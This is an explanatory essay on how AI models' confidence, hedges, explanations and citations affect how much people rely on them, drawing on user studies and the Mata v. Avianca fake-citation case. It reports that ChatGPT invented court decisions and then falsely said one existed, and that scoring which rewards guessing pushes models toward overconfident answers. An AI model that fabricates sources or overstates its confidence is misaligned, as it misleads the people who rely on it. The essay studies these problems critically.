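The student who asked for a percentage had a good reason, because a message that varies from answer to answer can show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and adds "I'm not sure" to 8 of its 10 wrong answers and 9 of its 90 right ones. Nearly half of the 17 hedged answers are wrong, compared with 2 of the other 83. A user could find 8 of the 10 mistakes by checking only the hedged answers instead of all 100.

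For a hedge to work, users also have to respond to it. Bo and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which first-person wording such as "I'm not sure" reduced overreliance on unreliable answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers responded to how sure an explanation sounded. But people who respond to stated confidence will also do so when that confidence is misplaced.

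Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten puzzles. On eight puzzles the label was appropriate, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was misleading, and on the other five it was medium.

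| | Label pointed the right way | Label pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Automation bias here is the ratio of how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice to how often they kept it, so a score of 1 means both happened equally often. Conservatism bias is the ratio of how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice to how often they switched. Its score of 6.29 means that when right advice came with low confidence, people mostly kept their wrong answers.

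The labels were almost useless. Of the 15 that were marked high or low, eight were right, which is about the rate expected by chance. A participant who knew this would have ignored the labels and followed the advice, because the script was right half the time, while people in a pilot study solved only about a quarter of the puzzles alone. Participants evidently trusted the labels instead.

The 20-point rise is probably larger than a real system could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it matches whether the individual answer is right, so their calibrated labels amounted to telling people which advice was right. Calibration in the usual sense is weaker, since a well-calibrated model can still give right and wrong answers the same confidence. The misleading and helpful labels also appeared on different puzzles, and mistakes on one set may have been easier to correct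 than mistakes on the other.

Current models fall between these two extremes. One of the 2026 studies described earlier found that models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of nine points, which could lead users to skip checks worth making.

Those studies also found that the gap varies between questions and between models, so correcting for it by subtracting nine points may work for one assistant but not for another.

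### How scoring can reward guessing

Models may give overconfident answers partly because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing can reward a model for guessing when it doesn't know, much as some school exams do. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a student should never leave a blank, because even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average.

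A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right. The examiner chooses a threshold *t*, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and takes away *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Then:

average score for answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − *t*) reduces it to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 60 per cent likely to be right:

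| Threshold *t* | Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The choice of penalty can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while a second leaves 30 blank, gets 62 right and gets 8 wrong. Without a penalty, the first model wins by 70 points to 62. With a threshold of 0.5, which deducts one point per mistake, the second wins by 54 to 40. A company that picks its models by the unpenalised score will choose the first, which makes nearly four times as many mistakes.

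No single confidence threshold for answering suits everyone. For someone who wants ideas for a quiz, a wrong answer may do only as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold would be 0.5. For someone checking a dose, a wrong answer may do a hundred times more harm. A model can let users apply their own thresholds by answering and stating its confidence, instead of abstaining at one threshold for everyone.

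Developers can also score a model's stated confidence. One standard method counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the stated confidence to get a penalty. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time but always gives its confidence as 100 per cent has an average penalty of 0.40. If it always gives 60 per cent instead, the average is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the lowest possible for any fixed figure. Training a model to reduce this penalty rewards accurate confidence, at least on the kinds of question in the training set.

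OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how each company wants its models to behave, both say that the models should express uncertainty. But this guidance can conflict with the tests a company uses to compare versions of a model. If those tests count only right answers, a version that admits ignorance will look worse than one that guesses.

### The costs of hedging

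Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer confident answers, because an assistant that hedges honestly may lose users to one that doesn't. Participants in a study by Fregosi and colleagues rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87 on a four-point scale of usefulness. They rated advice only slightly higher when its confidence label matched whether it was correct (2.21) than when the label was misleading (2.09).

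An underconfident assistant can also cause underreliance, even if its answers are excellent. Study participants mostly stuck to their wrong answers when correct advice came with low confidence. If an assistant hedges too often, people may stop noticing the hedges, just as they learn to ignore an oversensitive smoke alarm.

How much an assistant should hedge depends on what its users stand to lose. Suppose 10 of its 100 answers are wrong, a check takes 5 minutes and always finds an error, and users check every hedged answer and no others:

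| Answers hedged | Errors among them | Time spent checking | Extra time per extra error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 8 | 150 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 500 minutes | 175 minutes |

If an error wastes an hour, the assistant should hedge on 30 of the 100 answers. Hedging on all 100 would be the same as the constant warning, and users would find only two more errors, each taking nearly three hours to find. If an error wastes only 20 minutes, hedging on 10 is enough.

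The table is based on the assumption that users check hedged answers. Some users will instead discard them, and a user who discarded all 30 would lose 22 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. For a user with no better source, that may be worse than no hedging at all.

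## Explanations, sources and prompts to check

Users who see a hedge learn that an answer may be wrong, but not where a mistake might be or how to find it. Designers have tried having assistants explain their answers, link to sources, or make people think before they accept an answer. Many of these aids change how much people rely on an assistant, but fewer help them decide when to rely on it.

A researcher can tell the difference by comparing the share of right answers people accept with the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose users accept 80 per cent of an assistant's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. An aid that moves these figures to 90 and 70 increases reliance, and one that moves them to 60 and 40 reduces it, but the gap stays at 20 points. An aid that moves them to 85 and 45 doubles the gap, because users have become better at telling right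 answers from wrong ones.

### Explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An assistant called "Theta" answered four of the eight correctly. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but had instructions not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

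| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gap is negative in the top row because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The important result is how each aid changed the gap.

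Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not statistically significant. Links helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

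An aid that fails this test can still leave users with more right answers if the assistant is good enough. Compared with links alone, explanations alone led people to accept 4.8 points more of the right answers and 14.6 points more of the wrong ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, the two aids do equally well when

*p* × 4.8 = (1 − *p*) × 14.6

which gives a *p* of about 0.75. Above that, people would do better with explanations, because rejecting a right answer becomes the more common mistake. The exact figure depends on these unusually misleading questions and assumes that people would go on accepting answers at the same rates.

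Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but ignored them and 19.5 per cent when there were no links. The links may not explain all of this difference, because people who open them may be more careful anyway. People who opened a link still followed Theta's wrong answer in 63 per cent of cases, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

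Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which users could notice without a link to a source. In its wrong answer about Brazil, for example, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South Americans lived there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted the three contradictory answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. No explanation of a right answer contained a contradiction, so anyone who spotted one could safely have rejected the answer. But the contradictions arose by accident on three particular questions, which may have been easier in other ways. Users also can't rely on contradictions to reveal every wrong answer.

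Asking the assistant follow-up questions did little good. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, then had them try again with follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

Links help only if readers can judge what they find when they open them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 physicians working in dermatology judged cited sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a research system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. Before keeping or changing their own answer, the physicians had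 to say whether each passage supported CORA's answer, so they could not ignore the citations.

Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Where either the physician or CORA had started out right, but not both, what happened next depended heavily on whether the citations seemed convincing:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
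|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA, physicians accepted 77 per cent of its right advice and 65 per cent of its wrong advice, a gap of 12 points. Otherwise, they accepted 34 per cent of right advice and 8 per cent of wrong advice, a gap of 26 points. So physicians were worse at telling right advice from wrong once a citation had convinced them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. For example, a paragraph on a drug's usual dose may seem to support a claim that the drug is safe in pregnancy, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

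Chanda and colleagues describe this as a safety risk, and it is one for the patient of a physician who drops a correct diagnosis. But their figures also show that apparent support was a useful clue. In the cases in the table, CORA was right 121 times out of 144 (84 per cent) when a citation seemed to support it, so switching to its answer was usually a good choice. Even without apparent support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases, yet the physicians mostly kept their own answers. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions instead of 608. They could not have known this, because nobody had told them how accurate CORA was.

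The study can't establish that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see support and to switch. The 34.8 per cent rate for wrong advice that appeared to be supported is based on only 23 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 per cent. Everyone saw citations, so some of the rise in accuracy might have come from CORA's answers alone or from a second chance to think.

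### Making people think first

Another approach is to slow people down so that they think for themselves before accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs of this kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions, with people who received AI suggestions for decisions about nutrition. People either had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings would probably reject the most effective ones.

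Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three milder measures with plain advice. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, received good or bad advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. Some saw the advice with a reminder to verify it. Others saw red highlighting on the words to which the model had assigned low probability. A third group got the reasoning without the final answer, and had to work out for themselves what it implied. These are the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from a participant's first answer:

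| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |

The reminder did best, which is surprising for a message that never changes. It may have prompted people to reread the question. But the result was barely statistically significant, Bo and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made, and the reminder produced no clear improvement on the jar task.

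Highlighting lowered acceptance of right and wrong advice by similar amounts. One likely reason is that a model can be uncertain about which word to use even when it is not uncertain about the fact. For example, it may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" when describing a jar, and the highlighting would then draw attention to a harmless choice of words. Participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

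Leaving out the answer had its clearest effect on the jars, where participants had to do the last step of the calculation. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and towards bad advice from 85 to 57 per cent. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took on their first estimate. The extra work made them less likely to use the advice, but not much better at judging it.

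Bo and colleagues point out that answering alone before seeing advice already makes people think, so even their plain-advice group had some of this help.

### When checking costs less than the work

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by it, which may explain why so many explanations fail to help. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no reason to check, so they either accept the answer or do the work themselves. In the paper's experiments, people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard but the explanation made the AI's mistakes easy to see.

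For example, suppose someone asks an assistant whether 8,633 is a prime number. Working this out by hand could take many divisions. If the assistant replies that it is not prime because 89 × 97 = 8,633, the user can confirm this with a single multiplication. If the assistant replies that the number "fails the standard tests for primes", the user has an explanation but no easier way to check the answer.

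By the checking rule given earlier, if 5 per cent of answers are wrong and an error wastes an hour, a check that always works is worth doing only if it takes 3 minutes or less. Suppose researching the question from scratch takes 20 minutes, and checking every statement in a long explanation takes 15. The explanation makes checking faster, but it still takes too long for a sensible user to bother. A link to the exact sentence that settles the matter might cut the time to one minute, which would make the check worthwhile.

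This fits Kim and colleagues' results. An explanation of a factual answer consists mostly of more factual claims, each as hard to check as the answer. A link at least saves the user a search. But participants spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a link, compared with one minute when they did not, and they earned nothing extra for being right.

A quick check is also not enough if it is unreliable. Chanda and colleagues highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage to save the physicians time, but the physicians still saw support for many wrong answers.

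### Invented court cases

Lawyers who cite court decisions that an AI invented are harder for this theory to explain, because checking whether a decision exists takes a minute or so and failing to check can lead to a fine. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing the airline over a knee injury filed a brief in March 2023 that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, had not used ChatGPT before and thought it was a kind of search engine. Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed the brief.

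Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) shows that the two lawyers failed in different ways. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the brief's contents were true, but he had read it only for style and looked up none of the cases. Schwartz checked at least one. He knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision, and he searched for a case called "Varghese" but could not find it. He still cited the case, or at least stood by it later. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before filing the brief or before sending the court supposed copies of the decisions.

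Schwartz testified that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and "just never thought it could be made up". He had also confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases, which may have reassured him. Judge Castel did not believe all of this. The airline's lawyers had already told the court they could not find the cases, and Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith by continuing to defend them. Schwartz's account is therefore doubtful evidence of what he believed.

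The invented "Varghese" decision also contained clues that it was fake. It began as a claim over one man's death and became a claim by another man who had missed a flight. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist". According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

If Schwartz's account is at least partly true, the time needed for checking was not the main obstacle. Suppose a brief has ten citations, each takes a minute to look up, and filing an invented one creates 100 hours of extra work for the lawyer. Looking them all up is worthwhile if the chance that the brief contains a fake is greater than 10 ÷ 6,000, or 1 in 600. But a lawyer who thinks the chance is zero has no reason to spend even one minute checking, and will look for another explanation when a search finds nothing.

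The case is now famous, so ignorance is a weaker excuse, yet courts still find invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 cases as of late November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits the decline mostly to better AI tools and does not consider the problem major.

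Most of the cases in the total involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and many of them may not know how to look up a decision. The database also leaves out everyone who checked a citation, found that it was false and deleted it, so it can't show how often people skip the check. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a study of millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 that found no spike in invalid citations. The researchers suggest this may be partly because humans also make many citation errors.

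Looking up a citation also catches only some of an AI's mistakes. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Catching a false statement about a real case may require reading the whole decision, which could take half an hour rather than the minute needed to look up the citation. As models stop inventing cases, the errors that remain may be the ones that take longest to find. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) found that even specialised legal research tools that retrieve real documents gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time, though those tools are now several generations old.

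### Doubting, checking and deciding

Schwartz's failed search shows why researchers need to look at more than whether people accept an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that studies often treat as one: whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether the check affects what they do. It also distinguishes attempting a check from finding an error. LoDuca never suspected anything. Schwartz checked and correctly found no trace of the case, but did not act on that result. A reminder to verify might have helped LoDuca, but Schwartz needed to know what a failed search meant.

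Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to AI advisors that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer-service chatbot. All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. So when an aid reduces reliance on wrong answers, researchers often can't say whether people checked more or just accepted fewer answers.

The review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while telling people where a system typically fails looked more promising. It cites work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Such descriptions let users concentrate on checking the doubtful answers. For the assistant in the running example, which is much better at coding than at tax, the warning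 would be "check anything about tax" rather than "AI can make mistakes". The evidence is still limited, and none of the studies tested whether people naturally check some subjects more carefully than others.

Customers may have even less reason to check an organisation's chatbot than lawyers have to check ChatGPT, since the organisation ought to know its own rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the review also discusses, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Judges have made lawyers responsible for checking court filings, so in both settings the duty falls on the party better able to check.

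### Checks that run without the user

A law firm can check every citation automatically before it files a brief, so that catching errors doesn't depend on each lawyer's suspicion. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test of AI models on this task. An agent built on GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web, caught every invented case in the test set and 82.8 per cent of all citation errors. It found 82.6 per cent of misquotations and 84 per cent of citations that misrepresented a case. It also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had missed in briefs written before language models existed.

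These figures leave out false alarms, which could lead lawyers to ignore the agent. The agent also missed about one misquotation in six. A lawyer who treats its approval as proof that a brief is sound would be relying on one AI to check another, so a person should still read the few citations on which a case depends. For the rest, an automatic check has an advantage over any reminder or link because it runs even when nobody suspects an error.
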